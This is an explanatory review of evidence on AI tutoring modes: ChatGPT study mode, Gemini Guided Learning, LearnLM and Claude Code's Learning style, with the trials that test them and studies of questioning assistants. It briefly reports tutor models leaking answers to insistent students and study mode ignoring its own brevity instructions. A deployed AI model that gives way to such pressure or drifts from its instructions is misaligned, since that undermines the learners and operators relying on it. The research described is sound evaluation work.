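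*Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026) measured more directly how often chatbots give away solutions. Judges held conversations with small versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, using several teaching strategies. ChatGPT gave an immediate solution in 21 percent of cases and a partial one in another 33 percent. Gemini did so less often. These were small models without the companies' study modes, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a student would encounter today.

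In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) found that many freely available tutor models, including some trained specifically for teaching, gave the answer to students who kept insisting. GPT-5 withheld answers far more reliably, but its hints sometimes revealed too much.

Stronger models therefore seem better at following a rule against stating the answer, which agrees with what Furze saw with o3 and GPT-4o. The subtler kinds of leakage may be harder to remove. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), by a teacher of college writing, describes a clear example from about seven months after the launch. Study mode said it wouldn't write an essay on whether social media is good or bad for society. When the teacher chose the negative side, it supplied a list of common harms to pick from,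 then a thesis sentence with three blanks. After the teacher submitted an opening paragraph, study mode criticised it and provided a rewritten version as an "example".

By then, study mode had chosen the possible arguments, the structure and most of the wording. Each step could pass for a hint, but a student could have copied the result into an essay. No single line of an essay is the answer, as it would be in a fraction problem, so a rule against giving the answer forbids little.

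The same teacher had better results with mathematics. When asked to write 0.000084 in scientific notation, the teacher deliberately gave the power of ten as −7 instead of −5, and study mode spotted the mistake and explained how to correct it. But a request for help with calculus produced about two pages of dense, textbook-like prose. When Furze asked for help with the word "synecdoche" (a figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole), study mode asked him several questions and added a quiz before he could reply to any of them. OpenAI's launch instructions called for brevity and a good back-and-forth, so study mode failed to follow its instructions in both cases.

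Two teachers' trials can't establish how common such failures are, and OpenAI may have changed the mode since. Automatic tests could cover far more conversations, but *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* notes that AI judges don't match human ratings on every aspect of teaching, and that good scores for single replies don't guarantee a good conversation. In the essay example, for instance, a judge who saw only the list of harms, or only the sentence with blanks, might reasonably have passed it.

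### Claude Code's learning style

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, writes and edits a program's files on request. When Anthropic opened learning mode to everyone, it also gave Claude Code two teaching styles. In the Explanatory style, Claude writes all the code and adds short notes about its choices. In the Learning style, it adds the same notes but leaves some of the code for the user to write.

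Anthropic's current documentation, *Output styles*, explains how this works. Claude does the routine programming itself. When it reaches a part that requires a real decision, such as how to handle errors, it leaves a gap of a few lines marked with the comment "TODO(human)". It tells the user what it has built so far, what to write and what to consider, then stops. Once the user has filled the gap, Claude comments on the new code and carries on.

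Tessl's *Claude Code now lets you customize its communication style* has an example in which Claude programs Battleship, a game where players guess where their opponent's ships are. Claude writes most of the code but leaves the user to write the function that decides where the computer fires next. It suggests firing at random, targeting the squares most likely to hold a ship or following a pattern, and the user has to choose one and program it.

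Unlike study mode, the Learning style lets Claude do most of the work and leaves the user the parts where judgment matters. A student solving a fraction problem needs the answer only to learn from it, but a programmer usually needs a working program. Bent hopes that programmers will become "really good engineering manager[s]", who don't write most of the code but understand how it fits together.

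Shen and Tamkin's quiz results give some reason to think writing part of the code could help, but the largest loss they found was in the ability to spot errors. Someone who writes five or ten lines of a program makes few errors of their own to find and gets little practice at finding Claude's.

Users can also easily abandon the style. It consists of system instructions, and Anthropic states that "nothing enforces it". A user who does not want to write the Battleship strategy can switch styles with one command and have Claude write it in the next message.

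## What the trials of study mode and Guided Learning found

OpenAI and Google have each run a randomised trial of their own questioning mode, and both report gains. College students offered ChatGPT's study mode did better in one of two exams, and school classes that used Gemini's Guided Learning made more progress in mathematics than classes taught as usual. But neither comparison group had AI. Students who ask an ordinary chatbot for explanations can also learn more than students without one, so these trials can't show that the questioning style caused the gains.

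### Study mode before two exams

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial with over 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. OpenAI divided them into three groups. One group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI-generated search summaries turned off. The other two used versions of study mode that guided students in slightly different ways. Each study session nominally lasted 40 minutes, and students took quizzes beforehand so that OpenAI could adjust for what they already knew.

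In microeconomics, students offered study mode scored about 15 percent higher than the group without AI. This is a relative difference, so if the comparison group had averaged 60 out of 100, the study mode groups would have averaged about 69. The advantage was similar for both versions of study mode. In neuroscience, students offered study mode scored a little higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

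OpenAI says that technical and onboarding problems affected how long some students spent studying neuroscience with study mode. That may well explain the weaker result, though companies tend to look harder for such problems after a disappointing result. The subject might also matter, since microeconomics has many problems to work through in steps, and an assistant that asks questions may have less to offer someone who mainly needs to memorise the parts of the brain.

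These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include students who barely used study mode. Students didn't have to do well in the exams to take part, so they had little reason to push themselves. OpenAI described the results as early and said it was still analysing the data. It also acknowledged that a single exam can't show whether a gain lasts.

The announcement doesn't give a confidence interval or an effect in standard deviations, so the 15 percent is hard to compare with other trials. When OpenAI launched study mode, it said it intended to publish a deeper analysis as it ran longer studies, but no full paper on this trial seems to be available. One clear success in two subjects is encouraging but limited evidence.

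### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

Google tested Guided Learning on a larger scale with Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for the world's least-served learners. Their trial, reported in *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026), involved 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the team randomly chose about half the classrooms to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The rest carried on as usual. The students' accounts allowed only Guided Learning, so nobody could switch to ordinary Gemini.

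The teacher opened each lesson by explaining its aims and checking what the class already knew. Students then worked with Gemini in pairs, sharing a tablet or computer. One student, the "driver", typed, while the other, the "navigator", took notes and helped think through the questions. They swapped roles in the next lesson. Afterwards the class discussed what it had learned and the teacher summed up. Teachers had to prepare by setting objectives, writing the opening prompts for students to type and putting the beginnings of useful questions on the board.

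A lesson with Guided Learning differed from an ordinary lesson in more than Gemini's questions. Students also had a partner, a device, a carefully planned lesson, and a teacher who moved from pair to pair. *Teaching with Gemini* states that the teachers' contributions were as essential as the technology. Better training can't explain the gain, because all the teachers attended the same one-day course before they knew which classes would get Gemini, and many taught classes both with and without it.

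Excitement may explain some of the benefit. Teachers described students rushing to lessons and asking for more time with Gemini, and that enthusiasm could fade after eight weeks. But a teacher of a class without Gemini organised extra lessons outside school hours to help those students keep up. If other teachers did the same, the trial would have underestimated the benefit.

### How large the gain was

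Classes assigned to Guided Learning finished 0.258 SD ahead (95 percent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488), which would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. This is a large effect for a school programme. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomised education trials in which the median effect was 0.10 SD. But the confidence interval is wide, and its lower end is close to zero.

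The estimate also depends on an adjustment for students' earlier scores. The Guided Learning classes started about 0.17 SD behind, and comparing final scores alone gives a gain of 0.216 SD, which isn't statistically significant. Adjusting is standard and makes sense here, but a result this close to the significance threshold could easily have missed it with a slightly different set of classrooms.

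Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025) calculated in advance that 48 classrooms would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.257 SD, according to the trial's public registration, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students' Mathematics*. The trial's estimate was almost exactly that size. A trial this size would usually miss a much smaller effect, and when it does detect an effect, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. It would not be surprising if a repeat found 0.15 SD.

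Google also describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning, based on how much students in low- and middle-income countries typically learn in a year. Dividing the gain of 0.258 SD by those figures puts a typical year's learning at only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD. The students didn't cover a year and a half of mathematics in eight weeks, and the move from the 50th to the 60th percentile describes their gain better.

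*Teaching with Gemini* estimates a larger gain of 0.380 SD for students who completed the intended 12 hours. About 69 percent of students in the Guided Learning classes reached 12 hours, and the calculation in effect divides the average gain by that share. This assumes that students who fell short gained nothing. A student who completed ten hours probably gained something, so 0.380 is likely too high.

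The same report estimates a gain of 0.016 SD per hour of use, or only about 0.19 SD for 12 hours. The two estimates differ by a factor of two because they spread the same overall gain differently. Neither is based on comparing heavy users with light users, so they don't establish that students who used Guided Learning more also learned more from it.

### Who gained

Students who began with stronger mathematics benefited more. According to the team's model, an average student gained 0.25 standard deviations (SD), a student who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, and a student who started one SD below average gained about 0.05 SD. Guided Learning therefore widened the gap between stronger and weaker students, which Google calls the opposite of its ambition.

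The team suspects that motivation, computer skills and reading ability held weaker students back. But students' reading scores at the start made no detectable difference to how much they gained, even though Guided Learning involves a lot of text and teachers said that many students struggled with it. Perhaps a partner who could read well made up for one who couldn't, or perhaps students needed to know some mathematics before they could answer Gemini's questions, as Bjork's warning about undesirable difficulties would predict.

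The effect also differed sharply between grades. Grade 8 students gained about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 students did 0.08 SD worse with Guided Learning than without it. Only 16 of the classrooms were in grade 7, so the apparent harm may not be real, but nearly all the evidence of a benefit comes from the older students. The report gives the results by grade in its appendix, but Google's public announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), doesn't mention the difference.

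### What Gemini and the students wrote

Students and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages during the trial. Gemini asked scaffolding questions in 76.4 percent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1 percent. The rest were mostly messages such as greetings and clarifications. Weighted by length, students were trying to build understanding or skills in 91 percent of the conversations and mainly wanted solutions in 5 percent.

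The share of students' conversations aimed at getting a solution fell from 25 percent in the first week to 6 percent in the last. Students in the Turkish trial similarly stopped asking for answers when their chatbot wouldn't supply them. Gemini also gave fewer direct solutions after the first two weeks, perhaps because students were asking for fewer. Google switched the classes to a newer Gemini model near the end.

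These figures are good evidence that Guided Learning usually worked as designed in these classrooms, but weaker evidence about who did the thinking. Counting questions can't establish Ghahramani's claim that the approach "ensures that the cognitive heavy lifting remains with the student", because a question can give away the hardest step.

Another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, sorted the messages into these categories, so its mistakes affect the percentages. Teachers wrote the prompts that students typed to begin a lesson, so the students' interest in understanding came partly from the teachers. Because students shared devices, the team couldn't match conversations to individual test scores or check whether students who got more questions from Gemini learned more.

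### A questioning model with a tutor watching

Google's earlier British trial tested LearnLM, the model trained for teaching, rather than Guided Learning itself. The trial ran in 2025 on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports the results for 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools.

When a student got the first question in a short unit wrong, Eedi offered help. Ninety-one students always received a hint written in advance for that mistake. The other 74 chatted with a tutor, and for each chat Eedi randomly chose whether the tutor worked alone or supervised LearnLM. The developers told LearnLM to guide students with Socratic questions and not to reveal the answer. The supervising tutor read each of LearnLM's messages before the student saw it, and could edit or replace it.

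| Help after a mistake | Corrected the same question | Got any later question in the unit right | Got the first question of the next unit right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint written in advance | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM supervised by a tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column matters most, because it shows whether students could apply what they had learned to a new topic. Students who had chatted with LearnLM scored 10 points higher than students who had received hints. Their 5.5-point lead over students with a human tutor is less certain, with a 95 percent interval from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. The questions had four options, so guessing would get about a quarter of them right.

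LearnLM kept up with human tutors, which is impressive for a model from early 2025. The tutors sent 74.4 percent of its draft messages unchanged, and a later review found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts.

The tutors' edits suggest that their supervision still mattered. About 44 percent of the edits adjusted the pace, usually because more questions would have annoyed the student. One tutor described LearnLM trying to "dig a little deeper" with students who had already got the answer and just wanted to leave. The good results therefore came from a questioning model supervised by an experienced teacher who knew when it should stop, and a student using the same model alone might have given up.

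Slight evidence suggests that the questions themselves helped. One tutor recalled that LearnLM would ask students why they had chosen an answer, whereas the tutor's own main goal before the trial had been to find the misconception. Students with LearnLM did slightly better on the next topic than students with a tutor alone, and if other tutors worked the same way, they also got more questioning. But the two kinds of chat probably differed in other ways, such as the clarity of the explanations. Some tutors also said they had learned from LearnLM, and if they used its methods in their own chats, the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

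### The missing comparison with an ordinary chatbot

The gain in Sierra Leone is almost the same size as the 0.27 SD gain that Contractor and Reyes measured immediately after undergraduates studied with access to ordinary ChatGPT. The students and tests were so different that the comparison is very weak evidence about which assistant is better. But the undergraduates' gain shows that students can do better with an assistant than with no AI, even if the assistant isn't designed to ask questions.

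To find out what the questions add, researchers would have to give another group the same model under the same conditions, but with the questioning mode switched off. In Sierra Leone, that group would also have had the tablets, partners and planned lessons. OpenAI could have done this without adding a group, by giving one of its existing groups ordinary ChatGPT instead of a second version of study mode.

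The result could favour the questioning modes more than the existing trials do. In the Turkish trial, students with an ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam than students with no AI. If ordinary ChatGPT also lowers exam scores, study mode has a larger advantage over it than over a search engine. But study mode might have no advantage over it if ordinary ChatGPT helps students as much as it did at Middlebury.

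How much this matters depends on who is deciding. Some teachers in Sierra Leone had never used AI before, so their students would otherwise have had an ordinary lesson. An education ministry there can use the trial to judge whether the whole package is worth trying. For a college student with a ChatGPT account, though, the obvious alternative to study mode is ChatGPT with study mode off. OpenAI's comparison group revised with AI summaries removed from their search results, which very few students do.

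### Companies testing their own products

OpenAI and Google both make money from the products they tested, but Google did more to guard against bias. Khawar and colleagues registered the Sierra Leone trial in September 2025, before lessons with Gemini began in October, and named mathematics achievement as its main outcome. Google therefore couldn't switch unnoticed to a more favorable measure, such as how much students enjoyed the lessons.

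A British consultancy, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. Half of the questions covered material taught during the trial, and half covered other parts of the curriculum or earlier grades. Having an outsider write the tests is an important safeguard, because a company that wrote its own could favour the topics its product taught best. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither a registration nor an outside test-setter.

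The statistical plan for the Sierra Leone trial isn't public in the registry, so outsiders can check the main outcome but not every choice in the analysis. The team disclosed that it had dropped planned analyses of separate topics, such as algebra and geometry, because the tests had too few questions on each, which is a sensible reason. Fab AI led the evaluation, but a Google researcher led the writing of the report, and Google's announcement included the claims about years of learning and critical thinking.

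Registration also doesn't ensure that a trial makes the right comparison. Google followed its design, but that design had no group using ordinary Gemini. The company has promised to publish reports from a series of trials in several countries, which should make it harder to withhold a disappointing result. Including a group using ordinary Gemini in even one of those trials would be very useful.

### Trials by independent researchers

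University researchers have since come closer to comparing the effects of asking learners questions and giving them answers. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 American adults to write equations for fencing problems. In one problem, a rectangular yard has sides x and y, and a 10-foot gate on one side needs no fencing. With 500 feet of fence, the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

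Everyone had to try each problem before getting any help. One group then saw only the correct equation. Two others also saw an explanation, which in one group addressed the person's own mistake. The last group chatted with a Socratic tutor running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. On a problem involving a gate, one person in this group wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the equation would be with no gate, then how the gate changed it. When the person removed a whole side, the tutor asked whether the gate took up the whole side, and the person found the right equation. If someone still hadn't solved a problem after six replies, the tutor gave the answer.

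On three harder versions of the practised problems, the Socratic group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than the groups that read explanations. The difference was barely statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the reported figures, of about zero to 0.48 SD. The researchers predicted in their registration that the tutor would bring no benefit, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

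A more serious limitation is that the Socratic group practised for 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 minutes for the others, who might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more problems. The Socratic group also had no advantage on two questions that went beyond the practised skills. Everyone took the test straight after practising, so it didn't measure long-term retention. However, the Socratic group found the session less frustrating than those who read explanations, even though it took longer.

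In at least one way, this was a tougher test of questioning than a comparison with an ordinary chatbot would have been. People who saw the correct equation had already made an attempt, whereas students using GPT Base in the Turkish trial could ask for the answer before reading the problem. Asher and colleagues therefore give some evidence that questions help beyond making people try first, but none about what happens when people can get an answer whenever they like.

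Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, ran a much larger trial with over 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. All of them practised mathematics on a platform with videos, feedback and worked solutions, and a random half also had an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers. Separately, the researchers required a random half of the students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. This was meant to give students a reason to understand each answer, because a student who just takes the answer to one question will be stuck again on the next.

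Students with the tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. A week later, among students who had faced the three-in-a-row rule, those with the tutor did about three percentage points better on a question about the first exercise they had practised, a difference that was only marginally significant. They did no better on the matching question from a topic they hadn't practised. Oreopoulos, quoted in FutureEd's *From the Field*, saw "at least some hints that it has some positive value".

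A longer study didn't find large gains either. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students for two years with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's hint-giving AI tutor. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Research Study Repository*, an online list of education trials, lists the gain as 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Practice on Khan Academy without AI produces about as much. Students seldom used the tutor, which may be the main reason the gain wasn't larger.

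The most positive independent result comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and a randomly selected group of instructors introduced them a term before the others. Across the trial's 7,200 students, exam scores rose by 0.32 SD (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Most of the exams were supervised and on paper.

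Most of the instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, and 19 classes had coaching assistants that used Socratic questions. But the instructors also built role-plays, exam practice and guides to the course material, usually several in the same class, and Li and colleagues say the trial was too small to tell which of these approaches worked. Students in the other classes presumably still had ordinary chatbots at home, so this gain may better reflect an improvement over how students already use AI than the gains OpenAI and Google measured do.

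AI tutors can also do harm. The Stanford SCALE Initiative lists a university trial by Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and others in which access to an AI tutor built into the course lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of tutor in a small study of graduate students learning programming. Some students used a Socratic tutor, and others used a tutor that helped them write better requests to a chatbot. The Socratic group had learned more by the final session, although the difference took time to appear, and the researchers call their conclusions tentative. None of these later trials randomly assigned students to either a questioning assistant or an ordinary chatbot that would just answer them.

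### Measuring more than exam scores

Google's announcement has a heading about "protecting critical thinking", but the Sierra Leone trial tested only mathematics. OpenAI's trial tested only knowledge of two college subjects. A student could do well on either test and still accept whatever a chatbot tells them about a medicine or an election.

OpenAI has acknowledged that exam scores miss a lot. It has worked with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative to develop a set of measures that also covers persistence, motivation and how well students plan and monitor their own work. Researchers are testing it with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. When OpenAI announced the study in March 2026, it gave no results and didn't say what the comparison group would use.

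Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical of OpenAI for devising a new measure after mixed results on the old one. That scepticism is fair, particularly about the automatic grading of students' conversations with ChatGPT, because a conversation can follow every principle of good teaching and still leave the student no better at working alone. But the new measure also includes established tests of critical thinking, creativity and memory from outside OpenAI, which students take before and after using ChatGPT. Those tests would be informative if another group took them after using an ordinary chatbot, because 17-year-olds may improve over several months anyway.

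A more direct test of judgment is to give people bad advice and count how often they take it. Jaan Aru, who works on the Estonian study at Tartu, did this with Brett Puppart in a separate experiment listed by the Stanford SCALE Initiative. Participants accepted 56 percent of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. Those who had first read a short text about how to use AI accepted 49 percent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Researchers could use the same test to compare students after a term of study mode with others after a term of ordinary ChatGPT.

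## Assistants that question people's arguments and decisions

Much of the reasoning people do outside school involves deciding whether an argument holds up, whether to take advice, or whether they know enough to have an opinion. This reasoning is harder to mark than a mathematics test. Researchers have built assistants that ask people questions about such claims, essays and decisions. Some of these questions make people reject more bad arguments and suggestions while using the assistant, but it is much less clear whether people judge better afterwards, without it.

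### Feedback phrased as a question

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on AI questioning with 204 people. Participants read statements on socially divisive subjects and judged whether the reasoning was logically valid. The experiment compared three conditions: no feedback, an explanation from an AI system, and the same information phrased as a question.

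Microsoft's design guide *AI-framed questioning* reproduces one of the items. The statement is that government action can't achieve equality of opportunity, and the evidence given is that Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was repealed. The AI asked whether one bill's failure means that other government actions must fail too, whereas an explanation would have told the reader that it doesn't.

People identified flawed statements significantly better with the questions than with the explanations or with no feedback. The explanations helped less than the questions even though they came from a system that was always correct. Perhaps people skimmed the explanations or didn't trust them, whereas a question is harder to read without thinking. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want more information before deciding.

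The evidence in the equality example is false as well as insufficient, because the bill became the Equality Act 2010, which was still in force when the experiment ran. The AI accepts the failure as fact and asks only whether the conclusion follows. A reader could answer correctly and still believe that Britain had repealed its equality law. The question also strongly suggests the answer "no", so its wording may contribute as much to a correct answer as the reader's reasoning does.

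Another difficulty is that the reported gain concerns flawed statements, and someone who became suspicious of every argument would also catch more of those. To show better judgment, people also have to keep accepting good arguments.

The same laboratory has since tried the idea on people's own writing. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes a tool that finds logical gaps in an essay and either highlights them with an explanation or asks about them one at a time. In the questioning version, the writer has to put the problem into words before the tool marks the passage for revision. The pilot had only seven participants, far too few to compare the versions. One said the chatbot "let me think for myself", and another complained that it had asked about something the next few sentences already answered.

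That complaint points to a practical limit, because an assistant can only ask good questions about an argument it has understood. In a separate check on 100 short pairs of statements, the model behind Critical Inker correctly judged whether one statement followed from the other 87 percent of the time. When the model is wrong, Critical Inker may press a writer to repair an argument that was fine.

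A longer study by Pattie Maes, who worked on both projects, and other colleagues had less encouraging results for chatbots in general. Conner-Simons reports in *Your brain on AI* that participants judged news items over four weeks and were initially 21 percent more accurate at telling fake news from real with a chatbot's help. By the fourth week, they were 15 percent worse at spotting fake news without AI than at the start, though about a quarter felt they had improved. Danry and colleagues measured people's judgments while they could see the AI's questions, so their experiment doesn't show whether questions would prevent such a decline.

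### How MAIKE questions an essay

Favero and colleagues built MAIKE, an essay tutor that holds a longer conversation. When a student submits a short argumentative essay, a language model labels the main position, the claims, the reasons for them and any passages that address opposing views. It marks each part as strong or weak, notes anything missing and picks out the two weakest parts. Three more checks rate the whole essay on its logic, persuasiveness and fairness to other positions.

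The system then writes eight possible questions. Some quote a weak passage, while others address a weakness of the whole essay. A separate model call, named the Judge, chooses one. It prioritizes questions that address a weakness found in the essay, then those a student can answer without looking anything up.

Favero and colleagues invented an example of what should happen next. A student has written that AI makes learning easier because it gives answers quickly, and that getting the right answer means we have learned. MAIKE asks how getting the right answer shows that we have learned. The student concedes that it might only show copying, and MAIKE asks what would show more. The student suggests being able to explain why the answer works and to solve a similar problem without AI.

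All of this takes place in Think mode, where the conversation is about the argument. Before each reply, the system updates its notes on what the student seems to understand and which issues remain open, decides what the reply should achieve, drafts three versions and selects one. A reply may contain only one question, whereas Perczel and colleagues noticed that ordinary chatbots tend to ask three or four at once.

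MAIKE switches to Write mode when the student feels ready or after five exchanges, and asks how the essay should change. It may point out that a claim needs qualifying, but the student has to write the new sentence. In the example, the student keeps the point about speed and replaces the claim about learning with the two checks. MAIKE then moves to another question. When the student resubmits the essay, MAIKE compares the drafts and begins again with a new diagnosis.

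A good reason to give revision its own stage is that a student can discuss an argument thoughtfully and still leave the essay unchanged. Favero and colleagues cite records from more than 14,000 students, about half of whom changed nothing after receiving AI feedback.

### More discussion, similar essays

Favero and colleagues tested MAIKE in June and July 2026 with 65 students, mostly about 17, at four Swiss secondary schools. Each student spent about half an hour writing an essay on whether using AI changes what it means to learn, then had about an hour to revise it with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 31 students to MAIKE and 34 to a control chatbot.

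The control chatbot also withheld answers and refused to write the essay. It used the same language model, screen, and Think and Write modes, but worked from a single set of tutoring instructions, with no diagnosis, question pool or notes on the student. The study therefore compares an elaborate questioning assistant with a simple tutor, not with an assistant that gives answers.

The analysis leaves out three students who hardly did the task, mostly because they went off topic, tried to hack the chatbot or asked it to write the essay. Among the rest, 56 percent of students' messages to MAIKE dealt with the argument itself, such as a reason or a counterexample, compared with 44 percent for the control chatbot. Students with the control chatbot wrote more about wording, grammar and where to put things. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared individual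 students and corrected for testing several outcomes, so it is only suggestive.

Students using MAIKE also returned to the conversation more often after making a substantial edit to their writing. They ended that round of discussion after 63 percent of such edits, compared with 80 percent for students using the control chatbot.

About 40 percent of students in each group improved their essays overall. Teachers who didn't know which chatbot a student had used gave higher overall scores to the final drafts of 12 of the 30 MAIKE students and 13 of the 32 control students. The logic of the argument improved for 34 percent of control students and 17 percent of MAIKE students, the opposite of what one would expect from a tutor designed to question arguments.

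Overall scores fell for three students in the control group and none in the MAIKE group. Favero and colleagues suggest that MAIKE's diagnosis might protect students from unhelpful changes. But the difference is very weak evidence for that, because if three declines fell at random among these 62 students, all three would be in the control group about 13 percent of the time.

The essays were also hard to score. The teachers agreed no more often than chance on two of the five qualities, use of evidence and fairness to opposing views, and the team dropped both from the analysis. Socratic questions ought to improve these qualities, so the study could have missed a real benefit. It was also small, and an hour is little time to get better at arguing.

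One pattern does support the design. MAIKE users who more often discussed an idea and then made a substantial edit tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.49), while the correlation among control students was slightly negative. The researchers looked at thirteen such measures and call the result exploratory. Able writers may also be better at both using a discussion and improving an essay.

Other studies of Socratic writing tutors have had better results. Favero and colleagues report that Namaziandost and Teng found larger gains in critical thinking and argumentation with a Socratic agent than with a generic chatbot or no AI. In a study by Wang, students writing in a second language improved their use of evidence and counterarguments more with an assistant that only asked questions than with ordinary feedback from teachers and classmates.

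### Making people stop before they accept

MAIKE starts from the student's own text, but at work people more often start from something the AI has written and have to decide whether to use it. To help with that decision, designers have borrowed a method from medicine and aviation called cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can go on. Examples include a checklist before take-off and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first.

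An AI assistant might delay its suggestion or withhold it until the person asks. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe a 2021 study in which Buçinca and others found that such measures reduced overreliance, the tendency to follow an AI when it is wrong. Explanations of the AI's advice reduced overreliance less, because people can take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. People tended to find the most effective measures frustrating.

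Ghosh and colleagues studied which kind of thinking a prompt should force users to do. In their experiment, 214 participants did writing tasks, such as one based on a set of product reviews, for which the AI produced a plan and a draft. Many AI tools now produce such plans, which are lists of steps, before carrying out a long request. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

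With the product reviews, for example, someone looking for assumptions might notice that the plan treats people who write reviews as typical customers. Someone answering a what-if question might work out how leaving out the oldest reviews would change the report. Both are sensible, but only the first person is questioning whether the plan was right to begin with.

The assumptions exercise reduced overreliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Combining it with the what-if exercise seemed ineffective or even harmful. Participants, however, thought the what-if exercise was more helpful. Students in the Turkish trial had also misjudged what helped them, so a company that chose its prompts by asking users which they liked could easily pick the wrong one.

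### Written reasons for each decision

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested a blunter form of cognitive forcing in a university data science course. Students each wrote a short data analysis proposal, and GPT-4.1 then gave them eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had told the model to make four sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. The others recommended irrelevant data, drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, or proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

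The main comparison involved 129 students. All had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and a randomly chosen half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% |
| Decision with a written reason | 86% | 41% |

This addresses the problem that Danry's experiment left open. Writing reasons did not make students reject more of the good advice, so it did more than make them suspicious. The gap between how often they accepted sound and flawed suggestions grew from 16 percentage points to 45. Laziness can't explain the result either, since students had to write a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion.

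The students' reasons were often poor. Those who accepted flawed suggestions most often wrote something vague, such as "worth adding". Others applied a general rule, such as that extra evidence is always nice to have, without considering whether this evidence was any good. Some reasons for rejecting suggestions were just as weak. A few students rejected every flawed suggestion with "Not really necessary". They made the right decision, but perhaps not because they had seen what was wrong.

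Students were best at explaining the flaw in the illogical conclusion, which they could find by reading carefully. Spotting a fictitious reference requires knowing the field or looking the reference up. Asking people for reasons makes them use what they know, but it doesn't give them knowledge they lack. The workers Lee and colleagues studied similarly had trouble checking AI output on unfamiliar topics.

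The exercise also took longer when reasons were compulsory. Excluding students who accepted everything, the typical student spent about five minutes on the eight decisions, compared with two minutes when reasons were optional. The extra time is reasonable for one proposal, but someone who handles a hundred suggestions a day would soon be typing "worth adding" without thinking. A trial of one class activity can't show how quickly this would happen. Tao and colleagues also didn't test whether students became better at spotting bad advice later, when nobody asked them for a reason.

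Half of the suggestions in this trial were bad, far more than most people would tolerate from a writing assistant. Users have less reason to check an assistant that is wrong one time in fifty, and they may more easily miss its few mistakes.

### Saying "I don't know"

Before people can judge an answer, they have to decide whether they know enough to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured this decision in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Each person was asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

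Some people could also get advice from an AI. The researchers deliberately used a model that got these questions wrong almost every time, and in one experiment they replaced it with wrong answers prepared in advance. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing if they declined to answer.

The table shows how often people declined to answer.

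| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prepared wrong answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

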